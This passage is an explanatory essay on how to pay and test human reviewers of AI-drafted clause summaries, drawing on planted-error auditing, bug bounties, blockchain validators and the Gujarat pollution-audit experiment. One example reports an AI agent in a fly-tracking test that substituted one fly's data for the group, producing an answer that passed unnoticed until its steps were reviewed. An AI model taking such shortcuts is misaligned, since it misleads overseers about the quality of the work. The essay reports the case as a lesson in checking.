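The bonus for solving any image changed how often people chose "solve" much more than it changed their answers. Some who gave the same answer as the AI had honestly agreed with it, but others admitted choosing "solve" only for the money. Paying reviewers for each correction could similarly lead them to reword summaries that were fine.

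Paying people only where the AI was unsure worked better, though it raised overall accuracy by one percentage point. Holstein and colleagues report that gain as highly significant, but with 60 people in each group, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation would normally be well within chance. People paid this way also accepted the AI's answer outright less often, and that drop is too large to be chance. They found the work more mentally demanding and finished fewer images.

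Making people answer for their mistakes is another option. In a 2000 study of automated cockpit aids, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people who had to account for their overall performance or accuracy deferred to the automation less. According to the AEA RCT Registry entry *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, researchers at IIMB, an Indian business school, are running a similar test with an AI forecasting tool, varying whether people are accountable for its errors. The experiment is due to end in December 2027.

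### Paying for the review itself

Academic journals are a useful comparison because they have long relied on reviewers whose care the editor can't observe. In a study published in 2014, Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor tested several incentives on 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics*. Cutting the deadline from six weeks to four made the typical review arrive about 12 days sooner. Offering $100 for meeting the shorter deadline saved roughly another eight days. Publicly posting how long each referee took had a smaller effect, mostly on tenured professors. None of these changes had much effect on the quality of the reports.

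The $100 depended only on speed, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of multiple tasks would predict hastier reviews. But quality didn't fall, which suggests that referees have other reasons to be careful, such as wanting the editor's good opinion, and that a deadline bonus doesn't displace them. Referees must also write a report, which is much harder to fake than an approval.

In 2025 *Critical Care Medicine* published a trial in which it offered some reviewers $250 per review. About 53% of those offered money agreed to review, compared with 48% of the others, and their reviews arrived about a day sooner. The payment didn't depend on how well reviewers did the job, and the journal's editors saw no difference in quality between the two groups' reviews.

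A buyer who pays $3 instead of $2 for each approved summary should expect more people to want the work, and they may return it sooner. But a reviewer still gains by approving summaries without reading them.

### Reviewers without the time or the skill

Shaw and Nave also gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle and others as long as they liked. On a puzzle without AI, accuracy fell from 47% to 33% with the time limit. Among those who regularly used the AI, it fell from 20% to 12% on puzzles where the AI was wrong. But people who consulted the AI followed its wrong answers about as often with the time limit (72%) as without it (75%). The time limit therefore lowered accuracy mainly by making people worse at the puzzles.

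If a reviewer has too little time, a buyer can fix that by paying for more, provided the reviewer uses it. Checking the work of AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, can take a lot of time. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data Society, describes a system of five agents asked which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Reading them takes about half an hour, which costs $30 if the reviewer is paid $60 an hour.

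Most of Passi and Singh's evidence comes from a computational biology lab that tests agents on its own kind of work. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies walked with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer was close enough to pass. The researchers found the shortcut only by reviewing the agent's steps. A reviewer paid a bonus for correct answers would have earned it by approving this one.

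Sometimes one well-chosen check replaces a lot of reading. The project's lead researcher, called Ryo in the report, plots the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. In a walking fly they should alternate, so if they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This takes moments, but only somebody who knows how flies walk would think of it. It can also miss errors. Of two programming languages that the lab uses, one numbers video frames from zero and the other from one. If an agent overlooks this, it attaches every label to the wrong frame, and the plot still looks plausible.

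Passi and Singh argue that companies give users pause buttons and approval prompts without the knowledge to use them, so users take the blame for failures they had little chance to prevent. Their fieldwork follows people whose job is to find faults in AI agents, so it shows how hard careful checking is but not how often ordinary users attempt it.

Better presentation can help reviewers who are willing but struggling. Jain's raters did best when they saw only the search results and quotations the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict. They got 73.3% right, compared with 67.3% for raters with no help, a bigger gain than the bonus produced. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a study of 308 people, found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers whether they were right or wrong, while links to sources made them rely less on the wrong ones.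 For the clause summaries, this means putting the original clause next to the summary and leaving out the AI's account of why the summary is correct.

Practice helps as well. In a later round of Jain's experiment, raters working without AI help got 74.1% of the hard sentences right, up from 67.3%, though some of them may have been better raters to begin with. By then the AI's quotations no longer improved raters' accuracy.

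### When the skill wears off

AI may also take away the practice that makes people good at checking. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion piece with no data on lawyers, asks how long a lawyer who only reviews AI-drafted contracts would still be able to notice what a draft has left out. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) cites his own experiments, in which people who were used to getting direct answers from an AI became worse at spotting even its obvious errors.

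Medicine provides some of the best field evidence. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics where experienced doctors had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In the colonoscopies they still did without AI, the share of patients in whom they found a precancerous growth fell within months, from 28% before the AI arrived to 22% afterward. The study compared two periods and was not randomized, so something else might have changed as well.

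The World Economic Forum article suggests regular practice without AI, just as pilots must sometimes fly without autopilot. In the contract review, writing 20 summaries by hand at $10 each would cost $200, a tenth of the cost of checking all 1,000. The practice would also benefit the reviewer's later clients, so no single client has much reason to pay for it. A law firm that pays for it can be undercut by one that doesn't, at least until clients can tell which firm checks better.

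## Can a buyer pay for checking it cannot see?

Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, asks how to motivate someone whose whole job is to check. An earlier draft (Rahman, 2010) opens with Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to count the till every night and tell her if the money doesn't match the bills. She has no time to count it herself, so only Bob knows whether he counted it.

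A flat wage gives Bob no reason to count the till, because he collects it either way. If Ann pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob will report one every night without opening the till. If she pays it for reporting a match, he will report a match every night, even when a waiter has been stealing.

In Rahman's solution, Ann occasionally takes money from the till without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on all other nights only if he reports none. Bob can't know which report will earn his wage until he has counted.

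Suppose counting costs Bob $5 in effort. If Ann takes money on half the nights, a guess is right half the time, and any wage above $10 makes counting worthwhile. If she takes money one night in ten, Bob can report "no mismatch" every night and be right nine times out of ten, so the wage has to be above $50. As with accuracy-based pay, the wage has to exceed the cost of a check divided by how often something is wrong. But here Ann decides how often something is wrong, and the buyer of the clause summaries could do the same.

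### A bounty for each real error

A buyer who doesn't want to tamper with the work could pay the reviewer a bounty for each AI mistake they correct and nothing for approving a summary. A check costs $2 and finds an error with probability p, so the bounty has to be at least $2 ÷ p. At that minimum, the average pay is $2 per summary at any error rate, because the reviewer earns the bounty on a share p of the summaries. Accuracy-based pay costs so much more because it also rewards the reviewer for everything the AI got right.

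| Error rate p | Bounty per error | Average pay for 1,000 summaries | Chance that a careful reviewer finds nothing and earns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $40 | $2,000 | Almost zero |
| 1% | $200 | $2,000 | Less than 0.01% |
| 0.4% | $500 | $2,000 | 2% |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $2,000 | 37% |

When a reviewer is paid for finding errors, that pay becomes riskier as errors get rarer, and a reviewer who dislikes risk will want extra money to accept the risk.

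The buyer also has to know the error rate, p. A bounty of $40 is right for an error rate of 5%, but if the rate falls to 1%, the reviewer earns only 40 cents per check on average and stops checking. Offering $500 per error, the whole loss that a correction prevents, would keep the reviewer checking for as long as checks are worth doing. But at an error rate of 5%, the buyer would then pay $25,000 in bounties to avoid $25,000 in losses, leaving the whole benefit to the reviewer.

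A bigger problem is that somebody has to judge every claim. A reviewer who earns $200 per correction has a reason to find fault with good summaries, just as some people in Holstein's experiment chose "solve" only for the money. The buyer isn't neutral either, since it pays for every claim it accepts. Rahman raises a similar objection to a 1972 proposal by the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz that the monitor should own the firm's profit. The monitor would pay the workers out of that profit, and so would lose money by admitting that they worked.

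Software companies that pay outsiders to find security flaws regularly deal with this. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) cites an earlier finding that less than 25% of the reports sent to major bug bounty platforms were valid. Google's own staff sort the reports, remove duplicates and pass each problem to the right product team, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025). If reviewers of the clause summaries were no more accurate, ten real errors would arrive with at least 30 false ones. Judging them at ten minutes each would cost at least $400, a fifth of the price of the review.

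### Errors the buyer plants

The buyer can avoid judging claims by paying only for errors it planted itself. Suppose it picks 50 of the 1,000 summaries at random, makes sure it knows the correct version of each, and plants one error in each. It pays the reviewer $40 for each planted error they correct. Every summary then has a 5% chance of containing a planted error, so checking one earns the reviewer $2 on average and skipping it earns nothing. The buyer pays a careful reviewer $2,000 for the whole job.

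That calculation doesn't depend on the error rate p, so the reviewer has just as much reason to read each summary after the AI improves. The single bonus for a perfect job also cost about $2,000, but to award it someone had to establish that all 1,000 summaries were right, whereas here the buyer needs to know the right answer for only 50.

Yin and colleagues, whose impossibility theorems don't apply to such a bonus, work out the general version, which they call sentinel auditing. For each item, the buyer in effect tosses a weighted coin to decide whether to show the reviewer a wrong AI answer. The reviewer knows the planting rate and the bonus, but not which items contain plants. They raise their effort until

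planting rate × value of the bonus × extra chance of catching an error = extra cost of the effort

where both "extra" terms refer to trying slightly harder. In the simplest version, the chance of catching an error equals the effort e, a number from 0 to 1, and the effort costs e² ÷ 2. The reviewer's best effort is then just the planting rate times the bonus. With a planting rate of 10% and a bonus of 8, the effort is 0.8, and the reviewer catches 80% of errors whether the AI is wrong once in 20 items or once in 2,000. The bonuses average 0.64 per item, twice what the effort costs the reviewer.

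The buyer can plant fewer errors and pay more for each, for example ten errors at $200. Rahman shows that, in theory, the buyer can keep making tests rarer and payments larger indefinitely. For bug bounties, Gersbach and colleagues find that one planted bug is enough. In their model, outside researchers decide whether to search a program, and the cheapest way to attract them is to plant a bug that anyone who searches will find. In their example with two researchers, one possible real bug and a small prize budget, planting a bug raises the company's net benefit by about a quarter. Planting helps most when real bugs are likely or very costly, or when the budget is small.

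One planted error is not enough for the clause summaries, because a reviewer who knows there is only one, worth $2,000, will find it about halfway through on average, collect the money, and leave the rest unread. With 50 errors planted at random, the last one turns up around summary 980 on average, so even a reviewer who knew there were 50 would skip only about 20 summaries.

Planted errors also let the buyer estimate how many real errors remain, which no other contract so far does. If the reviewer corrects 40 of the 50 planted errors, they are probably catching about 80% of errors, so if they also corrected eight real ones, about two more are likely to remain. Planting errors makes them less rare too, which might help reviewers catch them, since radiologists and luggage screeners tend to miss things they rarely see.

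### When the reviewer only flags

To earn $40, the reviewer has to supply the correct summary, which requires reading the clause. If the reviewer only had to flag doubtful summaries for someone else to correct, they could flag all 1,000 and collect $2,000 without reading any. The same problem arises with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a lease allows subletting, because a reviewer can reverse every answer without reading the lease.

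Rahman solves this in a second example, with a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. The owner occasionally tells Friday in secret to do nothing, and pays Robinson more for correctly reporting the rarer event. In the contract review, the buyer would pay $2 ÷ 95%, or $2.11, for each clean summary the reviewer passes, and $2 ÷ 5%, or $40, for each planted error they flag.

| What the reviewer does | Average pay per summary | Profit after the cost of checking |
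|---|---|---|
| Checks every summary | $4 | $2 |
| Passes everything unread | $2 | $2 |
| Flags everything unread | $2 | $2 |

Paying a few cents more for each correct report makes checking the reviewer's best choice. This contract costs twice as much as paying for corrections because a reviewer who guesses can always make $2 a summary, and a careful one must earn at least that much. The buyer can recover most of the difference by calculating pay over the whole job. If it pays nothing for passing clean summaries and deducts $2.11 from the reviewer's bonuses for each clean one they flag, a reviewer who flags everything earns nothing, and the average cost falls back to roughly $2.

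The table compares the four contracts. The last column gives the error rate above which the pay is less than the losses it prevents.

| Contract | Average pay per summary at p = 5% | Average pay per summary at p = 1% | Worth using when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-based pay | $40 | $200 | 6.3% |
| Bounty for each real error | $2, plus judging claims | $2, plus judging claims | 0.4%, or more with the cost of judging |
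| Planted errors, reviewer corrects them | $2 | $2 | 0.4% |
| Planted errors, reviewer flags them | $4 | $4 | 0.8% |

At an error rate of 1%, the buyer gains $3,000 if it pays for each planted error that is corrected and $1,000 if it pays for flags. These figures leave out the cost of planting the errors. If each one takes $5 worth of time to make, the cost rises by 25 cents per summary, and the break-even error rate for paying for corrections rises from 0.4% to 0.45%.

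### Evidence on paying by test results

Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on a Pew survey of how Americans judged Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's messages after the 2020 election, and on data describing the structure of proteins. The task was to estimate a statistic, such as the share of people who approved, from AI predictions and a limited number of human labels. With planted errors, the buyer needed about 80% less money to reach a given precision on the survey data, and about 70% less on the protein data.

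The reviewers in these tests were simulated, and the program assumed they would choose exactly the effort the formula predicts. The savings therefore show how expensive the other payment methods are in the model, but are weak evidence of how real people would respond. The scheme still did better than the alternatives when the simulated reviewers valued the bonus at only a quarter to three-quarters of what the buyer expected.

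A buyer can plant errors only in work that has right answers, and some work has none. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study annotators who choose the better of two AI responses. Companies use these choices to train their models, but people can honestly disagree about which response is better. In the paper's model, an annotator thinks carefully about some share of the items and picks at random for the rest, and the company wants to know whether that share is high enough.

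The usual way to check annotators is to have an expert judge some of the same items. Liu and colleagues calculate that on three of four real datasets, an expert would need to examine between 100 and 500 items to assess one annotator reliably. They conclude that if the annotator labels 1,000 items a week, the company might as well pay the experts to do the labeling. They propose giving annotators some items twice and counting how often the two answers match. In their model, an annotator who is always careful and never changes their mind always matches, while one who is careful 80% of the time matches on 90% of the repeats. This often takes fewer test items than using an expert, especially when the choices are close.

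Sending the same clause summary twice wouldn't expose a reviewer who approves everything unread, because both answers would match. The buyer would have to change the summary the second time, which would make it a planted error.

Liu and colleagues also compare two ways of basing pay on noisy test results, a single bonus for reaching a pass mark and pay that rises steadily with the score. They measure how far each falls short of the ideal contract, which the company could use if it saw quality directly. Quadrupling the number of test items cuts the shortfall to about a quarter under steadily rising pay, but only to slightly less than half with the pass mark. A pass mark mostly motivates people whose scores are near it. This result favors paying $40 per planted error over a single bonus for finding, say, 45 of the 50, at least for a reviewer who dislikes risk and can adjust effort in small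 steps.

### Planted tests in practice

Rahman lists many organizations that plant tests. The US Transportation Security Administration adds images of bombs to airport X-ray screens and sends people through checkpoints with hidden weapons. Government investigators have smuggled nuclear materials across the US border and obtained Medicare billing numbers without the proper paperwork. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near randomly chosen officers to see who would hand them in. In most of these cases, the people tested risk losing their jobs or being prosecuted, and they don't earn a bonus for each success. The examples show that planting tests is feasible, but not what a $40 bonus would do.

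Crowdwork comes closer. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, mixes in images whose quality is already known, and Yin and colleagues note that labeling systems often use such items to screen workers and to trigger bonuses or penalties. AI makes this method much weaker. When workers had to produce every answer themselves, any item with a known answer tested their effort. If an AI suggests the answers and is right 99% of the time, a worker who accepts every suggestion will pass 99% of the tests. To test whether workers check, the platform needs test items with wrong suggestions, and few of its existing items will have them by chance.

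Blockchain engineers have worked on an extreme form of this problem. A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. To save computing, systems called optimistic rollups do the calculations elsewhere and post only the results, which stand unless someone disputes them, usually within a week. Validators, who recheck these results, must redo the calculations at their own expense. *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that validators typically earn nothing for this as long as every posted result is correct. This is the same problem as in the clause review when p is close to zero.

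Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, describe a system called Truebit that relies on planted errors. They reject paying people for checking, because that gives no reason to check properly, and they reject paying only for bugs, because nobody looks for bugs they don't expect to find. Truebit therefore makes sure that there are some. It works like this:

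1. The computer doing a calculation commits itself to a correct answer and a wrong one.
2. Random numbers, which the checkers can't see, decide which one it presents. It has to present the wrong one about once in every thousand tasks.
3. A checker who disputes a forced error wins a jackpot large enough to cover the cost of checking all the tasks in between.
4. The computer then reveals the correct answer, so the customer gets what they paid for.

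In the contract review, a planting rate of one in a thousand would mean a $2,000 jackpot. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that funding the jackpots and the dispute system would add 5 to 50 times the cost of the calculation, partly because checkers dislike irregular pay.

Arbitrum, another blockchain project, proposed testing validators without planting errors. Its "attention challenges" require validators to prove that they have done the calculation or pay a penalty. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) explains that planted errors and attention challenges both give checkers a reason to work that doesn't depend on how often a real error occurs. Lee's *Looking for Attention* (2025) notes that people had discussed attention tests for years without a concrete design, and proposes one. The system picks a validator at random and asks for two numbers that only someone who has done the calculation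 would know. A validator who doesn't answer in time loses part of a deposit. In Lee's model, testing less than 1% of the time with penalties under $1,000 is enough to keep everyone checking.

A buyer of clause summaries could copy this by asking a question right after an approval, such as how many days' notice the tenant must give. The answer must be in the contract but not in the summary. This method puts no false statements into the work, but a $2,000 fee still limits the penalty for a wrong answer.

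Most of this blockchain work consists of designs and models, and the designs keep changing. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposed dropping the forced errors and jackpots and having several chosen participants each submit an answer. In *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, Mamageishvili and Felten (2023) compare rewarding validators only for catching false claims with making them post their own results at random times. They find that the smallest workable number of validators gives the lowest chance of failure, which suggests that adding a second reviewer doesn't always make a buyer safer.

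### Plants that reviewers recognize

If the reviewer can pick out the planted errors at a glance, they will correct those and ignore the other summaries. Recognizing only some of the planted errors also weakens the incentive to check. Suppose half of the 50 look slightly odd. The reviewer corrects those 25 for $1,000. Only 25 remain among the other 975 summaries, so each further check earns the reviewer $1.03 on average and costs them $2, and they stop. To keep them reading, the buyer would have to raise the bonus from $40 to $78, which nearly doubles the cost of the review.

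Yin and colleagues recommend two ways of planting mistakes. The buyer can alter a correct AI answer, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce mistakes the AI wouldn't make. Or it can reuse mistakes that the AI made in the past and somebody corrected, which look genuine because the AI actually made them. A law firm can't put another client's lease into this client's files, so it would have to recreate the same kind of mistake, such as leaving out a tenant's right to end the lease. If the buyer alters a number, the size of the change matters, because a careful reviewer might reasonably accept a tiny change and anybody would notice a huge one.

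The scheme depends on how likely the reviewer thinks it is that an ordinary-looking summary contains a plant, so the plants don't have to be perfectly disguised. In the simulations, the scheme did somewhat worse when reviewers put that chance at 80% of the true planting rate, but still better than the alternatives. Plants can also be easier to correct than real errors, as long as finding them takes the same careful reading.

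### Real errors that nobody pays for

A reviewer who is paid only for correcting planted errors still has a reason to correct the AI's own mistakes, because they have to act on each error before they know which kind it is. At an error rate of 1%, about 84% of the errors a reviewer finds are planted, so correcting an error earns about $34 on average.

However, Ann's contract can reward Bob for covering up theft. Suppose Ann takes money from the till as a test one night in 100, and a dishonest waiter takes some on five nights in 100. When the till is short, the chance that Ann did it is one in six, so Bob earns more by reporting that everything matches. Ann can avoid this by testing more often, or by paying much more for a correct report of a mismatch, as in Robinson's contract.

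Truebit pays a jackpot for finding forced errors and a modest reward for finding real ones. A buyer of clause summaries should probably do the same. If 1,000 summaries contained ten real errors, the buyer would have few claims to judge. The reward for real errors matters most when a mistake looks too strange for the buyer to have planted it, because without the reward the reviewer would know that correcting it earns nothing.

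### Leaks and double-dealing

Rahman admits that the scheme breaks down if people collude. Friday can tell Robinson that the owner told him to do nothing. A different payment rule can remove Friday's reason to share this for free, but it can't stop Robinson from buying it. In the contract review, a reviewer with a list of the planted errors could correct all 50 in under two hours and collect $2,000, so the list would be worth up to $1,900 to them. If the law firm plants the errors and also employs the reviewer, it has little reason to keep the list secret.

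Checkers can also share the work. To discourage this, Truebit shrinks the total jackpot when more than two checkers report the same forced error. Three checkers split three-quarters of the full jackpot and four split half, so a checker who finds an error has a reason not to tell the others.

Anchuri and colleagues, most of whom work for Offchain Labs, the company behind Arbitrum, study a single operator who does the calculation once and collects rewards under many names. As long as the total reward doesn't shrink when more names join, the number of truly independent checkers is at most

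1 + 2 × (cost of adding another name ÷ cost of doing the calculation)

On Arbitrum's main network, they estimate that this allows only two. Requiring each name to do much more work to claim its reward would raise the limit to 29. A buyer who hires three freelancers for independent reviews has the same worry, since one could read the contracts and sell notes to the others.

The buyer can cheat too. It could promise to plant 50 errors, plant only ten, and pay the reviewer $400 for a full review. It could also pass off a planted error as a real one and pay less for it. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that the buyer make a sealed record of the planted errors before the review starts, either by leaving it with a notary or by using a cryptographic commitment, a code that reveals nothing at first but can later prove that the buyer hasn't changed the record. For 1,000 clause summaries, emailing the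 list of planted errors to a neutral third party would probably be enough.

### Leftovers and resentment

A reviewer who catches 80% of the planted errors leaves ten in the finished work. If the buyer forgot to remove them, the expected loss would be $5,000, more than the cost of the review. Review software can restore the correct version as soon as the reviewer approves a summary, but nobody else should be able to rely on the summary before then. Preventing that takes some discipline in a hurried acquisition, where bankers and lenders may be reading the same files.

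To be useful, a planted error has to be a false statement about the clause. Rahman suggests a harmless alternative, in which Friday could change the color of his socks rather than stop working, and Robinson would have to report the color. The equivalent in a summary might be a misspelled name or an odd word, but a reviewer can spot an odd word without opening the contract, so the buyer would be paying for proofreading.

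Reviewers may also resent being tricked. A partner at a law firm will probably take it worse than an airport screener, for whom tests are part of the job. Yin and colleagues urge buyers to pay fairly and be open about their policies. The buyer loses nothing by being open, because the reviewer has to know the planting rate and the bonus for the incentive to work. A fixed fee with a bonus may also feel less like a trap than a fine for each plant missed.

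Resentment of the tests would do the most harm among reviewers who check carefully out of pride. These reviewers would do the job well for a flat $2 a summary, so the buyer gains little by testing them. If the tests destroy that pride, the buyer still pays about $2, but the quality of the checking now depends entirely on how well the buyer disguises the tests.

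## Does it matter who chooses and pays the checker?

In the contracts discussed so far, whoever paid the reviewer also lost money if an error got through. In many markets, though, the party whose work needs checking chooses and pays the checker. Companies hire the auditors who examine their accounts, and most companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings on them. A law firm does much the same when it drafts clause summaries with AI and hires a freelancer to approve them.

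Repeat business can reward carelessness when the law firm, rather than its client, hires the checker. Suppose a freelancer earns $2,500 for each job of 1,000 summaries, a careful check costs the freelancer $2,000, the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and ten jobs are available. If the client does the hiring, it will drop the freelancer once an error comes to light, which at this error rate is almost certain to happen after a job the freelancer didn't read. If the law firm does the hiring, it may drop a freelancer who reports many errors, because it might have to give its client a $20 discount for each one.

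| Who hires the freelancer | Profit from ten jobs if the freelancer checks everything | Profit if the freelancer approves everything unread |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer | $5,000 | About $2,500, because the buyer stops after the first job |
| The law firm | $500, because the firm stops after the first job | $25,000 |

A law firm that expected to pay for mistakes later would have more reason to want a careful freelancer. But the table shows why the promise of future work, a cheap way to motivate a reviewer, can backfire when the wrong party controls it.

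### Audits that cost less than doing them

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court required factories with high pollution potential to submit an annual audit. Each factory hired an audit firm, which was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and report the readings to the state regulator.

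The regulator thought the audit reports were too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality, even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 factories a year. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off any auditor who filed false reports.

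The prices also looked suspiciously low. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Auditors and factories both said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably making up at least some of the readings.

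### What the experiment changed

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on an experiment covering 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They picked 233 at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
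2. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money, which was enough to cover the cost of the audit and leave a small margin.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Repeating a sample of a checker's work like this is called back-checking. The colleges had a license for a different class of factory, so they never competed with the auditors they were checking.
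4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500. The average was still 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the factories under the ordinary system, without telling the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution under both sets of rules.

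Under the ordinary system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 73% of the factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. The back-checks also found more factories with very low pollution than the auditors had reported. A factory that wanted to look good would have welcomed a very low reading, so some of the false numbers probably came from auditors who wrote down a safe figure without measuring anything.

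The new rules cut the rate at which auditors falsely reported compliance by about 80%, from 29% to roughly 5%. Auditors still reported 39% of factories as just under the particle limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks, so some fabrication continued.

Factories with honest auditors also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because a more accurate report changed a factory's behavior only when the regulator was likely to impose a severe penalty. Factories that exceeded the limit by less than half rarely faced a closure notice or a power cut, while more than 70% of the regulator's actions against factories at over ten times the limit were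 that severe.

The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the ordinary system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings were genuine, because those factories had long records of violations.

### The same auditors behaved differently

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When the researchers compared each firm only with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the factories under the new rules. The comparison across all firms gave 15 points, so the difference isn't due to honest auditors signing up for the new system and dishonest ones staying away.

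It also rules out some other explanations. If extra income had given auditors the means to do better work, or if taking part in a study had put them on their best behavior, they would have done better work everywhere.

The evidence is a little weaker when the comparison uses back-checks to account for changes in actual pollution. For the same firm under both systems, accuracy improved by 0.15 standard deviations instead of 0.21, with too few observations to rule out zero. Both results still suggest that a buyer who checks a reviewer's references may learn less than they expect, because a reviewer who was careful for one client may approve work without reading it for another who pays differently.

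### Why the parts don't separate

The researchers gave every factory in the reformed group the whole package. With 473 factories, they couldn't have tested each part separately and got useful answers. They also doubted that the parts would work alone:

- If auditors are back-checked but the factory still chooses them, a reputation for leniency still wins business.
- If auditors get more money but nobody checks their work, they can pocket it or pass some of it back to the factory.
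- If the regulator assigns auditors but the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work, they still have a reason to skip the measurements.

The bonus started only in the second year, which gives some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the reformed factories had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Nothing similar happened at the other factories. However, the researchers had also shown each auditor how the formula would have scored their first-year readings, so some of the jump could have come from that feedback.

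The bonus was probably too small to work by itself. An auditor who fell from the top tier to the bottom lost 17,500 rupees per audit, but the researchers estimated that inventing the readings saved about 26,000 in travel and laboratory costs. The auditors must also have worried about something else, such as losing future assignments or their license, or cared about doing the job properly.

Back-checks may also have helped without the other changes. Toward the end, when back-checks reached factories under the ordinary system, audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked reported more accurately at other factories that still chose and paid them. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and suggest that these firms realized anyone could now be checked.

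The back-checks resemble Rahman's contract, which the study cites, but nobody needs to plant a violation because pollution already varies from one factory to the next.

### What Gujarat did afterward

The regulator changed its rules on 23 January 2015 in response to the study, according to the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which supported the research. The new guidelines assigned auditors to factories at random and required double-checks of their work. 3ie's account doesn't mention the central pool or the bonus for accuracy. In the experiment, funds raised for the study paid for the pool, so a permanent version would have needed a new source of money, such as a fee on every factory. Factories that pay their assigned auditors directly may find it easier to bargain over what the report contains.

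The announcement is good evidence that the regulator found the reform workable, but not that the reports stayed honest. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the effect might fade, for example if auditors and back-checkers began to collude. They estimated the reform's cost at about $1,300 per factory and its benefit from lower pollution at about $7,300, but called both estimates far from definitive.

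### Bond ratings and emissions tests

Credit ratings show a similar pattern, though the studies are not randomized. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the large agencies mostly charge the borrower. Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974, by which time its rival Moody's was already charging bond issuers. In a 2012 study, John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's when only Moody's charged issuers, and the gap disappeared once both did. Standard & Poor's ratings rose only for bonds that would bring in larger fees or had weaker credit, where the incentive to be generous was strongest.

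Duflo and colleagues also cite two studies of credit rating agencies. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with the business side, and disagreements between the two predicted later downgrades.

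Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, so comparing Moody's with Standard & Poor's can't show which agency was right. Charging investors is also a problem, because they can pass ratings on to others who haven't paid. The central pool in Gujarat avoids this because everyone who benefits from the checking can contribute, and none of them can withhold payment over a bad result.

In some places, car owners also choose who tests their vehicles' emissions, and they want to pass. In 2013 Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues published an analysis of 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars, and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Competition normally helps customers by improving what they get for their money. Here it helped them pass, which harmed the public by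 making the tests less accurate.

### Back-checks for AI work

A buyer who can't choose the reviewer can still back-check the reviewer's work. In the contract review, the law firm's freelancer approves 1,000 summaries, and the buyer pays someone else $400 to check 200 of them at random. If the freelancer read nothing and the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the second reviewer will find about ten errors. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, they will find about two, with a 13% chance of finding none. At an error rate of 0.4%, the chance of finding none is 45%.

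Back-checks caught more in Gujarat partly because more than 40% of the true readings were above the legal limit. The auditors also had to report a number, and an invented number is usually wrong even if the factory is clean. If a freelancer approves a correct summary without reading it, a back-check will find nothing wrong. The buyer could ask for something more specific with each approval, such as the page and line that support the summary, and back-check that too. But the freelancer may have an AI supply it, so planted errors are still a better test when the AI is rarely wrong.

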